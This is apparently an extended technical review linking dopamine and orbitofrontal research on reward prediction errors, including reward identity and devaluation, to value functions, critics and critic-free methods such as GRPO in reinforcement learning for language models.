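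The first experiment used blocking with neutral cues. Rats learned that A leads to X, and then A appeared together with a new cue, C, before X. Because A already predicted X, rats would normally learn little about C. In one group, a burst of dopamine accompanied the start of X on these trials. The rats then learned that X leads to food. When the rats that had received bursts later heard C, they spent more time at the food port than for a similar cue without bursts, so they had learned that C leads to X. But they didn't press the lever more for C than for the similar cue, although they did press for X, which had been directly followed by food.

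C had come before only eight bursts, which may have been too few to give it measurable value. It was also possible that extra value had caused the extra visits to the food port. In the second experiment, the two explanations predicted opposite results. Rats that hear A followed by B 12 times, and later learn that B leads to food, go to the food port when they hear A. After 48 pairings they no longer do, probably because they have come to treat "B after A" as a different event from B alone. When Sharpe and colleagues added a burst to each of 12 pairings, the rats behaved as if they had had many more pairings and went to the food port less, whereas extra value should have made them go more. They didn't press the lever to hear A either.

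In the third experiment, a cue, X, came before 280 bursts. After X, two sounds swapped outcomes, so the one that normally led to food led to nothing and the other led to food. The bursts helped rats learn this rule, but rats that received them pressed the lever for X no more than rats that did not.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a dopamine burst always adds value to whatever came before it. However, the conclusion about value depends on finding no difference in lever pressing, and the last experiment had only six rats in each group. Other researchers have found that a cue can gain value if they pair it many times with dopamine stimulation and nothing else. Sharpe and colleagues cite this work and report that their own rats would press a lever to have their dopamine neurons activated. They think dopamine has different effects in different situations. Their experiments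 show that bursts can cause a rat to learn what follows a cue without giving the cue measurable value, but they do not rule out that natural bursts sometimes do both.

### Devaluing a reward without new training

A stored value shouldn't change until the animal experiences the new situation. This is why the corridor agent made five unrewarded walks after food stopped counting as a reward. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) tested whether dopamine release also changes only after such experience in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*.

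Rats learned to expect a food pellet after a tone, and voltammetry measured dopamine in their nucleus accumbens. The rats then spent 30 minutes with unlimited pellets, with their ordinary chow, or with no food. Afterwards they heard the tone three times without food. A learner with a stored value should respond to the first of these tones as strongly as before, because it hasn't yet heard the tone while full.

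After a meal of pellets, the response to the very first tone was already smaller than in rats that had eaten nothing. After a meal of chow, the drop was clear only from the second tone. This is evidence against a purely stored value. (Each rat went through all three conditions on different days, so it could have learned a separate, lower value for the tone when full. That seems unlikely, because on those days the response to the tone soon recovered.)

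However, the drop doesn't show that the dopamine system tracks which food the tone predicts. If the system did, eating pellets should have had a bigger effect than eating chow, since it makes rats tired of pellets in particular as well as less hungry. But overall, the two meals had about the same effect. A single stored value multiplied by the rat's current hunger would produce this result without any record of which food was expected.

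Two other findings don't fit either simple account. The pellet itself triggered as much dopamine release after a meal as before. When the tone led to pellets again, the response to the tone recovered within two pairings, although the rats had just eaten. Robke and colleagues suggest that the unchanged response to the pellet restored the response to the tone, and that dopamine combines stored values with planning. An earlier study from the same laboratory, however, found that the response to food fell after a meal, perhaps because the rats in that study ate before the session.

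Researchers also disagree about a 2016 study by Papageorgiou and colleagues, in which rats ate their fill of one of two rewards. Dudhabhate and Costa cite it as showing that dopamine responses to the devalued reward fall at once. Robke and colleagues read it as showing a drop that wasn't specific to that reward, like the one in their own experiment.

### Splitting the error by need

Several models use multiple prediction errors instead of one. The simplest is *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024), which splits the critic into parts for different types of reward, such as food and water, and weights each part according to how much the animal currently wants that reward.

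The model explains an experiment in which rats learned that one lever went with sugary juice and another with unpleasantly salty water. When experimenters put them into a state resembling salt deprivation for the first time, the rats went straight to the salty lever. Suppose that lever predicts 1 unit of salt. If the weight on salt changes from −1 to 1, so does the lever's value, with no new learning, whereas a scalar critic would still have −1 stored.

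If the brain works like this, some dopamine neurons should respond more to food and others more to drink. Millidge and colleagues looked for this in the only suitable published recordings they knew of, from a 2014 study by Lak and colleagues. One monkey saw pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana while an electrode recorded dopamine neurons, 19 in total. Its two favourite rewards were the largest amount of juice and the largest amount of banana. If every neuron signalled the same error, neurons that responded strongly to one of these pictures should have responded strongly to the other. But the correlation between the two responses was close to zero and slightly negative. When they shuffled the trials for the two pictures 1,000 times, the correlation was higher every time.

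The responses of 7 of the 19 neurons depended significantly on the type of reward as well as its value. One fired more for larger amounts of juice but less than usual for the large piece of banana, the monkey's second-favourite reward. Another neuron, recorded on the same day, responded only to value, so day-to-day changes in the monkey's preferences can't explain the difference. Most neurons seemed to respond to a mixture of food and drink. A simulated network with such mixed neurons still learned the separate values.

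Lak and colleagues originally used the same recordings as evidence that dopamine neurons put different rewards on a common scale. The two interpretations are partly compatible, since all the neurons responded more strongly to more valuable rewards. But the recordings cover only 19 neurons from one animal, and Millidge and colleagues call their test preliminary.

Reward Bases also fits part of what Robke and colleagues found. Pellets and chow both reduce hunger, so both should immediately lower the response to a tone that predicts food. But the response should then stay low until the rat is hungry again. A later version of the model multiplies each error by the current need, which explains why animals learn less about food when they are full. That version also predicts a smaller response to an unexpected pellet, but the response didn't fall.

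### Splitting the error by cue

In 2024, Lee, Sagiv and colleagues proposed a feature-specific error model, which splits the situation that predicts a reward into features but treats the reward as a single number. Suppose an animal expects a return of 1, of which 0.7 comes from a light and 0.3 from its position. If the light suddenly goes out, the light-related dopamine neurons signal an error of −0.7, and the position-related ones signal no error. When a reward arrives, all the neurons receive the same information about its size. The errors across the neurons add up to the ordinary reward prediction error.

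This helps explain why some dopamine neurons seem to follow an animal's movements or its recent history of rewards. It doesn't explain the response to a change of flavour, because in this model a reward of the same size gives the same signal. Costa and colleagues also argue that neither this model nor Reward Bases predicts errors about neutral sounds, since both make predictions only about reward.

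### Dopamine as a teacher of what comes next

In 2018, Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman made the more radical proposal that dopamine teaches the brain a version of the successor matrix, which predicts future states or features whether or not they are rewarding. Each feature has its own TD error. Reward can be one of the features, and its TD error is then the classical reward prediction error.

Suppose a rat expects grape and gets punch. The error for grape is −1, the error for punch is +1 and the error for value is 0. These errors explain how a pattern across many neurons could identify the flavour. But they add up to zero, whereas the neurons fired more on average. For the model to fit, an unexpected flavour has to affect firing more than a missing one does. Stalnaker and colleagues think this is likely.

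The model also predicts errors for neutral sounds. When D follows A in place of B, the errors are +1 for D and −1 for B, even if neither sound has any value. If responses to sweet-for-sweet and sweet-for-savoury swaps are equal, the features would have to mark each odour separately. If "sweet" were a feature, two sweet odours would share it, and swapping them should cause a smaller error than swapping a sweet odour for a savoury one.

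Costa and colleagues think something like a successor model fits their results best, but their argument against hidden value is also a problem for a simple version of this model. When A comes to predict B, the sudden appearance of A produces an error for B as well as for A, so the total error should grow, but the measured response to A shrank. A successor model therefore also needs a separate novelty effect that fades with experience, which Costa and colleagues do assume.

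*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) points out that, with a successor matrix, a cue for pellets can also lose value as soon as the animal tires of them. This fits the quick drop in the experiment by Robke and colleagues, but not the similar effects of chow and pellets.

The table shows where the models differ in their simplest versions. For Reward Bases, that means one component for food and one for water.

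| Event | Single reward prediction error | Feature-specific errors | Reward Bases | Successor errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flavour replaces another of equal worth | No error | No error | No error | Errors for both flavours |
| Water replaces food of equal worth | No error | No error | Opposite errors for food and water | Errors for both rewards |
| A neutral sound follows the wrong partner | No error | No error | No error | Errors for both sounds |
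| First food cue after a large meal | Response unchanged | Response unchanged | Smaller response | Smaller response once food is worth less |

The flavour and sound experiments favour successor errors, while the recordings of responses to juice and banana fit either Reward Bases or successor errors. A model could also combine the two, with separate errors for needs and for sensory details.

To produce an identity prediction error, the brain must already expect a particular reward. This expectation may come from outside the dopamine system. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* (2024) links the midbrain responses to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, and to the hippocampus.

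## Where does the brain hold the identity of an expected reward, and does it guide choice?

The orbitofrontal cortex is the part of the prefrontal cortex on the underside of the brain, just behind the eyes. It receives signals from areas that process sight, smell, taste and touch, so it has the information to tell one reward from another. Neuroscientists disagree about what it does with that information. Some think it puts the value of every option on a single scale so that the brain can compare them. Others think it holds expectations about specific outcomes, such as chocolate milk from the left-hand well.

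Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, reviews the evidence for the first view. In monkeys, the firing of single orbitofrontal neurons varies with the size and probability of an expected reward and with the value of each offer. Stimulating the area while a monkey looks at one option makes the monkey favour the other.

These results don't rule out the second view, because a bigger reward is also a different outcome. To tell the two views apart, experimenters need different rewards that are worth the same. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Expectation-Guided Decision-Making* (Kahnt, 2022) describes a 2015 experiment from Kahnt's laboratory in which symbols predicted sweet or savoury food odours. The two odours were equally pleasant, and each came in a strong version and a less pleasant weak one. Activity in the lateral (outer) part of the orbitofrontal cortex varied with which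 odour people expected, while activity in the medial (inner) part varied with how pleasant the expected odour was, whether sweet or savoury. Both views may therefore be right about different parts of the area.

### From the midbrain to the orbitofrontal cortex

If the midbrain signals that the wrong reward has arrived, the brain should change its expectation. Howard and Kahnt looked for this change in the 23 people whose midbrains responded when a savoury odour replaced an equally pleasant sweet one. On each trial, participants picked one of two symbols and smelled the odour that went with it. Every 9 or 12 trials, the experimenters changed either the type of odour or which symbol gave the stronger odour.

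To measure what people expected, Howard and Kahnt used brain activity from between the symbol and the arrival of any odour. They compared its pattern with patterns from other parts of the session, when they knew which odour each symbol predicted. In the orbitofrontal cortex, the pattern was more similar to those from periods with the same type of odour, and did not detectably depend on which symbol gave the stronger version. The amygdala, a region deeper in the brain, did carry information about which symbol was better.

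People with larger midbrain responses to a change of odour also had larger changes in their orbitofrontal expectations afterwards (r = 0.48). A stronger midbrain response to an odour on one trial also tended to come before a bigger change in the orbitofrontal pattern on the next (p = 0.039). No other area that responded to the swaps showed this relationship.

We'd expect this if the midbrain error teaches the orbitofrontal cortex which reward to predict. But it is a correlation, and something else, such as how attentive people were, could have affected both areas. Odours may also be a special case. The orbitofrontal cortex has direct connections with the main smell area, and Howard and Kahnt suggest that it may form expectations about odours more easily than about other rewards.

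### Dopamine neurons after brain damage

The prediction should also affect the error, since the brain can't detect a wrong flavour unless it has predicted a flavour. For *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, a December 2024 preprint, Yuji Takahashi and three colleagues damaged possible sources of the prediction and recorded the effect on the error. Nine rats had damage to about half of the orbitofrontal cortex on one side of the brain. Nine others had similar damage to the hippocampus, best known for its role in memory and navigation, and five had a sham operation.

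The task was much like the earlier one with grape and punch, but the rewards were chocolate and vanilla milk, which the rats liked equally. One well gave three drops and the other gave one, and on some trials the rats could choose between them. The experimenters sometimes swapped the numbers of drops between the wells and sometimes the flavours.

The researchers recorded neurons on the same side as the damage. They found 80 probable dopamine neurons in the control rats, 110 in the rats with hippocampal damage and 90 in those with orbitofrontal damage. The main analyses used the neurons that fired more when a reward arrived, which numbered 46, 63 and 47 respectively.

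| Event | Control rats | Orbitofrontal damage | Hippocampal damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flavour changes | Firing rises, then falls as the rat learns | Firing is high before and after the change | Firing is low before and after the change |
| Extra drop arrives | Firing rises, then falls as the rat learns | Same pattern, but weaker | No significant change |
| Expected drop is missing | Firing dips | No significant dip | No significant dip |

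Takahashi's team describe the dopamine neurons as constantly surprised without the orbitofrontal cortex and blind to changes in flavour without the hippocampus.

### Why a lasting error suggests a missing prediction

Suppose a rat has learned to expect chocolate. The rat's identity error is 0 when chocolate arrives and 1 when vanilla first replaces it. If its prediction moves halfway to vanilla on each trial, the next errors are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

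If damage to the area supplying the prediction stops the rat from expecting any particular flavour, every drop is a surprise, and the error is 1 before the swap and on every trial after it. Firing therefore stays high when the flavour changes, as it did in the rats with orbitofrontal damage. If the damage had destroyed the brain's ability to produce the error, firing should have stayed low.

Firing did stay low after hippocampal damage, for changes in amount as well as flavour. The researchers suggest the hippocampus helps to keep a prediction firm until the reward arrives, rather than supplying the prediction itself. In their earlier modelling, hippocampal damage left the rats' expectations so weak that a new reward revised them without causing a prediction error.

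In the rats with orbitofrontal damage, the response to an extra drop faded as they learned, so some other area, perhaps the striatum, must have been predicting at least part of the value. But the missing dip could mean that orbitofrontal damage weakens predictions of value too. Takahashi, Roesch and colleagues (2011), in *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on orbitofrontal cortex*, had already found that such damage affects value errors.

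The evidence for a lasting identity error is also indirect. In the rats with orbitofrontal damage, firing didn't change significantly around the swap. The researchers interpret this firing as an error because its level was similar to that in control rats just after a swap, but neurons that had become more responsive to any drop of milk would fire in much the same way.

### Disrupting the prediction in people

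An experiment on people avoids part of this problem by comparing each person with themselves. In *Midbrain signaling of identity prediction errors depends on orbitofrontal cortex networks*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) temporarily disrupted the lateral orbitofrontal cortex of 31 people by aiming magnetic pulses at a connected area on the side of the prefrontal cortex. In another session, each person had a sham treatment that felt similar.

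After each treatment, participants learned which of three equally pleasant odours followed each of two symbols, and the pairings changed without warning. Liu and colleagues modelled the disturbance as slower learning. An error of 1 at the change drops to 0.1 the next time the symbol appears if the learning rate is 0.9, but only to 0.5 if the rate is 0.5. The model therefore predicts a normal response to the change itself and an unusually large one on the next trial.

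The midbrain scans fitted this prediction. The treatment made no detectable difference to the response when the odour first changed. On the next trial the response was larger after the real pulses (p = 0.032), but the difference had gone by the trial after that. The orbitofrontal pattern that distinguished the expected odours was also weaker after the real pulses. In the first of three scanning runs, when the pulses had disturbed the orbitofrontal connections most, participants given real pulses, but not the sham, predicted the odour less accurately just after a change than just before it. The later runs showed no significant difference between the treatments.

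This makes it more likely that the lasting error in rats was real, but the effects were small. The tests were one-sided, checking for a difference only in the predicted direction. The pulses also disturbed the area directly beneath them. People with larger changes in their midbrain responses didn't have noticeably larger declines in their predictions.

### Expecting a particular reward and choosing it

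A brain could store a reward's identity and still choose by value alone. In *Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices*, Witkowski, Henein and colleagues (2026) tested whether expecting a particular reward affects what people choose.

Thirty hungry people each smelled two food odours that they liked about equally, such as orange and popcorn. They first learned that two abstract symbols predicted one odour and two others predicted the second. In a separate task, they learned which odour they could collect on each of six cartoon planets. In the test, two symbols appeared on the screen and disappeared, and the participant then chose between a planet for one odour and a planet for the other. The experimenters gave no odours until the end of a block to prevent further learning from each choice.

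People chose the orange planet more often than chance when both symbols predicted orange, and favoured the popcorn planet when both predicted popcorn. Differences in how much they liked the two odours didn't explain the effect.

A single stored value can't produce this bias. If both odours are worth 1, every symbol and every planet has the same value, so the values don't link an orange symbol to an orange planet. Participants had never learned the symbols and planets together, so only the odour linked them. They also couldn't have learned to press a particular button after a particular symbol, because the planets appeared on the left or right at random.

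Witkowski and colleagues could tell from activity in the left lateral orbitofrontal cortex which odour people expected, before the planets appeared. They used patterns recorded on the first day, before anyone had learned about the planets. The method still worked when they compared only different symbols for the same odour, so it didn't rely only on what the symbols looked like. They found no such information in the amygdala, although earlier studies had linked it to this kind of bias. They suggest that showing two symbols at once may have hidden this information.

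A harder test used trials where one symbol predicted orange and the other popcorn, and people chose each odour about half the time. If expectations guide choice, the orbitofrontal pattern should look more like the one for orange before someone picks the orange planet. It did (p = 0.009), but the result depended partly on how the researchers defined the brain region. They had used data from all 30 people to choose the locations that best distinguished the odours on the other trials. When they instead chose each person's locations using only the other 29 people, the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). It remained significant in a version that excluded the symbols' appearance (p = 0.038). A search of the whole lateral orbitofrontal cortex also found a cluster that predicted choices, but it only partly overlapped with the original locations.

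The nucleus accumbens seems to affect how much an expectation influences choice. People with more activity there when the symbols appeared were more likely to follow them. On trials with high accumbens activity, a stronger orbitofrontal expectation of an odour went with a stronger signal for the matching button press in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area involved in choosing actions. On trials with low accumbens activity, the two were not significantly related.

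The bias is solid evidence that people use the identity of an expected reward when they choose. The scans are weaker evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex is responsible, because they show only that its activity is correlated with the choice.

### Which choices need the orbitofrontal cortex?

Experiments that disrupt the area can show whether it is necessary for guiding choice. In one that Kahnt describes, people learned which symbols predicted sweet or savoury odours, then ate a meal that matched one of the odours. People who had received sham pulses beforehand stopped choosing the symbols for the food they had just eaten, but those who had received real pulses aimed at the lateral orbitofrontal network kept choosing them, much as the agent in the food corridor kept walking after food lost its value.

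Monkeys with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex also keep choosing objects that lead to a food they are tired of. Yet Barack notes that they are as good as healthy monkeys at learning which objects lead to food, and that monkeys trained before the damage remember what they learned.

*Orbitofrontal Cortex Supports Behavior and Learning Using Inferred but not Cached Values* (Jones, Esber and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar split in rats. The rats learned that cue A leads to cue B, and later that B leads to food. With the orbitofrontal cortex switched off during the final test, they no longer responded normally to A, whose value they had to infer, but they still responded normally to B, which had led to food directly. *Targeted Stimulation of an Orbitofrontal Network Disrupts Decisions* reports the same split in people after magnetic stimulation.

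Many simple choices therefore seem to rely on a stored value outside the orbitofrontal cortex, perhaps in the amygdala or striatum. Rats in the lesion study with chocolate and vanilla milk went on choosing the larger reward, but the study can't test this because they still had a healthy orbitofrontal cortex on the other side. Better evidence comes from economic choice tasks, in which animals typically choose between different rewards in varying amounts. In *Real-time value integration during economic choice is regulated by orbitofrontal cortex*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2019) explain that switching off the area has no effect on rats in a standard task of this kind. In a 2020 study, Gardner and others found that rats do need the lateral part when they first learn such a task or have to change how they understand it.

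Not every study has found this. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off a lateral orbital area while mice chose between juices. The choices became much more variable, and the relative value of the juices changed erratically. Some people and monkeys with orbitofrontal damage also have trouble making choices based on value. By contrast, Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, conclude that rats use orbitofrontal value signals to learn from outcomes, not to choose.

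The orbitofrontal cortex contains a lot of information about value, even though simple choices often don't need the area. *Targeted Stimulation of an Orbitofrontal Network Disrupts Decisions* suggests that the area may always work out a value from the expected outcome, even when the brain has the same value stored elsewhere. Losing the orbitofrontal value would then make no visible difference as long as the two match. After a large meal they no longer match, and an animal without the orbitofrontal cortex has only the old stored value.

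This is the best reason to think brains keep both kinds of record. The stored value is enough for familiar choices, but knowing which reward to expect lets an animal adjust when that reward becomes less attractive. A brain could still look up the identity as a stored prediction, as in the successor matrix, without simulating each step towards the reward.

### Does the area store rewards or situations?

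The orbitofrontal cortex may hold the identity of a reward only because it keeps track of an animal's situation in general. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex as a Map of Task Space*, Wilson, Takahashi and colleagues (2014) proposed that this area represents the current state of a task, especially when the animal can't see everything that matters.

Their example is a task in which one of two options gives food for a while, and then only the other does. They modelled a healthy animal as a Q-learner whose state consists of its last choice and the outcome. Going left has the higher value in the state "chose left, got food", and going right has the higher value in the state "chose left, got nothing". These values stay useful after the food switches sides, so the animal can change its choice quickly. Their model of an animal with orbitofrontal damage has only one state, in which both options are available.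 It learns the first rule normally, but after each switch it has to unlearn the old values.

Both models store a single value for each action in each state, but they differ in what counts as a state. A state could include "the left well has chocolate", so most of the evidence about flavours and odours fits this theory too.

Some findings suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex does more than store information about rewards. In *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference*, Sadacca, Wied and colleagues (2018) found that the activity of orbitofrontal neurons in rats came to reflect which neutral cue followed which before the rats received any reward. In monkeys, other orbitofrontal neurons track the rule currently in force. AZoLifeSciences' *Researchers Reveal How the Brain Forms Hidden-State Inferences* (2025) describes an experiment by Schiereck and colleagues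 in which rats had to infer which rewards were available. When the researchers disrupted the orbitofrontal cortex, trained rats could no longer update that inference.

However, the theory's original example has become less convincing. Barack reports that in recent lesion studies, monkeys with orbitofrontal damage had no trouble when the rewarded options switched. In another experiment, monkeys had to remember without a cue which of two strategies currently applied, and those with extensive orbitofrontal damage did as well as healthy ones. The hippocampus and anterior cingulate cortex also represent task states, so once an animal knows a task, it may be able to perform it without the orbitofrontal cortex.

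One proposed compromise is that the orbitofrontal cortex sets or updates the values of states that other areas represent. This would explain why damage to it often spares familiar tasks but impairs choices after a meal has changed what a reward is worth. Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, or different animals. *Distinct contributions of anterior and posterior orbitofrontal cortex to outcome-guided behavior* associates the medial part with comparing values and the lateral part with learning which outcome follows a cue. *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit* points to striking differences between rodents and primates in how orbitofrontal neurons behave, so results from rats may not carry over to people.

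## What remains of a state's worth when the value function is discarded or never trained?

The agent in the food corridor compares stored values each time it acts. Many trained agents can't do this because their developers delete the critic after training or never train one, leaving only the policy. Language models trained by reinforcement learning normally run this way. A policy still reflects what earned reward during training, but it keeps less information about a state's worth than a value function does.

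### The policy gradient

A policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters, θ, in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. If the agent makes a single choice in state s, the expected return is

J = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π, so ∇π = π∇log π, where ∇ means the gradient with respect to θ. This gives

∇J = Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) Q(s,a)

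The right-hand side is an average over actions sampled from the policy, so the agent can estimate it by acting. It takes an action, observes the return and changes θ in proportion to the return times ∇log π(a|s). For an episode with many steps and no discounting, it sums one such term per step, using the return from that step onwards.

The agent can subtract any number b(s), called a baseline, from the return without changing the average, as long as b(s) doesn't depend on the action:

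Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) b(s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

A policy's action probabilities always add up to 1, so any changes to them add up to 0. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) traces baselines to REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method Williams published in 1992.

Suppose the agent at S either walks on for a return of 0.81 or takes the side exit for 0.5, each with probability one half. Let θ be the log-odds of walking on. Then ∇log π is 0.5 for walking on and −0.5 for the exit. The table shows how each choice changes θ without a baseline and with the state's value, 0.655, as the baseline.

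| Choice | No baseline | Baseline of 0.655 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk on | 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405 | 0.155 × 0.5 = 0.0775 |
| Side exit | 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 | −0.155 × (−0.5) = 0.0775 |
| Average | 0.0775 | 0.0775 |

Without a baseline, taking the side exit makes that exit more likely, because its return of 0.5 is still positive, so the policy improves only on average. With the value of S as the baseline, either choice moves θ in the right direction. The baseline makes learning much less noisy but doesn't change the average direction of the update.

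### What PPO's critic is for

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common actor–critic method, gets this baseline from the critic and uses the critic's TD errors to estimate the advantages that train the actor.

PPO also limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. At the common limit of 0.2, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage from 0.5 improves the objective only until the probability reaches 0.6. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, divides the full training loss into a policy term, a term for the critic's prediction error and a bonus for keeping choices varied.

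The finished policy doesn't need the critic, because calculating π(a|s) doesn't involve V(s). Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) use this fact in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* to train language models on mathematics. They discard the critic after training, so they can show it the reference answer, which the policy never gets. The question determines the answer, so including it doesn't change the correct values, but it makes them easier to estimate. In a small test, showing the critic the answer sped up training, although scores on other problems peaked earlier and then fell.

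De Oliveira and colleagues note that the actor and critic sometimes share layers to save memory. In that case, deleting the critic's output leaves layers trained partly to predict value, and these may still carry a value signal.

### How much a policy reveals about values

In one case, we can say exactly what the policy keeps. Suppose the agent maximises its expected return plus a bonus for variety:

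Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − τ Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

The temperature τ (tau) sets the size of the bonus. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't help, so Q(s,a) − τ log π(a|s) must be the same for every action. Averaging it over the actions gives the expression above, so this common number is the state's value with the bonus included. If we call it V(s), then

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ

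Researchers call this policy soft-optimal. If it has to plan over several steps, Q includes the later bonuses too.

Suppose the side exit from S now gives no reward, so that walking on is better by 0.81. At a temperature of 0.3, the odds of walking on are e^(0.81/0.3), or about 15 to 1. Someone who knows the temperature can therefore recover the gap of 0.81 from the policy. They can't tell whether the gap comes from food or water, because the odds would be the same either way.

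The policy's odds in S also don't show how good it is to be there. If the reward for both options were 10 higher, the odds would still be 15 to 1. The extra 10 would affect only earlier choices. For example, if the agent can choose between a door to S and another door, the door to S is now worth 9 more at γ = 0.9, and the agent picks it more often. If every episode starts in S, no earlier choice leads there, so the extra 10 doesn't affect the policy. At M and G in the original corridor, the agent can only walk forward, so the policy gives that action a probability of 1 whatever the food is worth.

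A single known reward is enough to fill this gap. An observer who knows that the side exit gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode can rearrange the formula to get V(S) = 0 − 0.3 × log 0.063, or about 0.83. This is slightly above 0.81 because it includes the bonus for variety. *VIMPO* (2026) uses a similar idea to train language models without a critic. It sets the value at the end of an answer to zero and trains the values implied by the policy to agree with the final rewards.

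Language models are often trained with a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, the reference model. The gap then appears as a change from the reference model's odds. If the penalty's weight is 0.3 and the reference model favoured the side exit by 10 to 1, a gap of 0.81 makes the new odds about 1.5 to 1 in favour of walking on. An observer would need both models to recover the gap.

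An agent that maximises reward alone keeps even less. Its best policy gives the better action a probability of 1, whether that action is better by 0.81 or by 0.001. Training approaches this limit gradually, but the probabilities along the way are hard to interpret too. If two actions start out equally likely and training follows the exact gradient in small steps, the logarithm of the odds, x, satisfies

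2x + eˣ − e⁻ˣ = gap × training time

With time measured in units that absorb the learning rate, a gap of 0.81 after 100 units of training gives odds of about 72 to 1, and so does a gap of 0.081 after 1,000 units, so an observer who doesn't know how long training lasted can't work out the gap. Once the computer rounds the probabilities to 1 and 0, no record of the gap's size remains.

### GRPO: comparing whole answers

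For a language model, the state is the question plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). The reward usually comes at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024, trains the model without a critic by comparing several answers to the same question.

Suppose the model writes four answers that earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. It then assigns each answer's advantage to every token in that answer.

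Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *PVPO* that the group's mean reward estimates the value of one state, the question before the model has written anything. In effect, GRPO treats the whole answer as a single action. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a result that GRPO implicitly computes something like a value. But GRPO assigns no value to any point inside the answer. If all four answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the reward-based update.

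*OPPO* (2026) describes an ideal form of credit assignment, in which a token's advantage is the change it makes to the chance of success. This is the undiscounted TD error, and its sum over an answer is the final reward minus the initial chance of success. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving a problem. Restating the problem doesn't change this, but choosing the right method raises it to 90%. The model then either gets the arithmetic right or makes a mistake.

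| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Ideal advantage | GRPO, in the group above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.5 | 0 | +1 or −1 |
| Choose the right method | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1 or −1 |
| Correct arithmetic | 1 | +0.1 | +1 |
| Arithmetic slip | 0 | −0.9 | −1 |

If the arithmetic is correct, GRPO reinforces the restatement as strongly as the choice of method. If the arithmetic is wrong, GRPO discourages all three steps, including the right method. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) also criticizes critic-free training for ignoring correct early steps in a failed answer.

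These mistakes largely cancel out over many answers. The model succeeds equally often however it restates the problem, so the updates for and against each wording average to zero. It succeeds more often with the right method, so training makes that choice more likely on balance. This follows from the result about baselines, since using the question's value in place of each later state's value changes only the noise in the updates. Strictly, the argument applies to Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Even then, the average update is scaled by a constant factor, because the mean includes each answer's own reward.

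GRPO can therefore teach a model to take useful intermediate steps without estimating their value. A step becomes more likely because it tends to occur in successful attempts, and the update does not separately record how much the step helped.

Values inside an answer can also be estimated without training a critic. VinePPO, as described in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), goes back to points in the middle of an answer, has the model continue several times from each, and averages the rewards. These values are temporary, and the extra continuations increase the computation needed for training.

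### Does training suffer without a critic?

In classical control tasks, training without a learned value function, or critic, usually hurts performance. De Oliveira and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO and several simpler baselines on five simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid robot walk. They ran each method ten times for a million steps. PPO with its critic did substantially better than every critic-free method on four of the tasks. On pole balancing, PPO often reached the maximum score and then got worse, perhaps because the researchers hadn't tuned it.

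However, the main comparison varied more than the critic, since PPO used a discount factor of 0.99 and updated every 128 steps, while the other methods used no discounting and updated only after whole episodes. In HalfCheetah, a running task whose episodes never end early, none of the critic-free methods learned until the researchers lowered the discount factor. The groups also combined episodes that could start in different states, which made them less suitable than groups of answers to one question.

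Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, with over 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They gave both methods the same objective for the actor and varied the batch size, which is the number of answers or attempts used for each update. One language model learned mathematics, and another learned to complete tasks by typing terminal commands.

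| Task | Smaller batches | Larger batches |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Best PPO version ahead by 1.9 to 2.7 points (batches of 4 and 16) | GRPO ahead or level (1,024 and 4,096) |
| Terminal tasks | PPO ahead by up to 5.9 points (128 and 512) | Level, within 0.6 points (2,048) |

This is what we'd expect if the critic mainly reduces noise. A large batch averages out the noise, but it can't remove the bias from bootstrapping on a critic's wrong values. GRPO overtook PPO most often when PPO relied heavily on bootstrapping. In the control tasks, a version of PPO that used its critic only as a baseline did almost exactly as well as one that bootstrapped lightly.

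Longer tasks need larger batches. When Wei and colleagues lengthened HalfCheetah episodes from 5 steps to 200, the noise-to-signal ratio of GRPO's updates rose from 144 to 4,032. At 200 steps, PPO with light bootstrapping still outperformed GRPO at the largest batch size, 65,536.

The critic can also save computing time, even though training it takes some. On the terminal tasks, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 in about a quarter of the time, an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with 342. At the largest batch size, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing. But each terminal setting had only one training run, and the critics had access to the tests used for grading.

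### Critics that barely distinguish states

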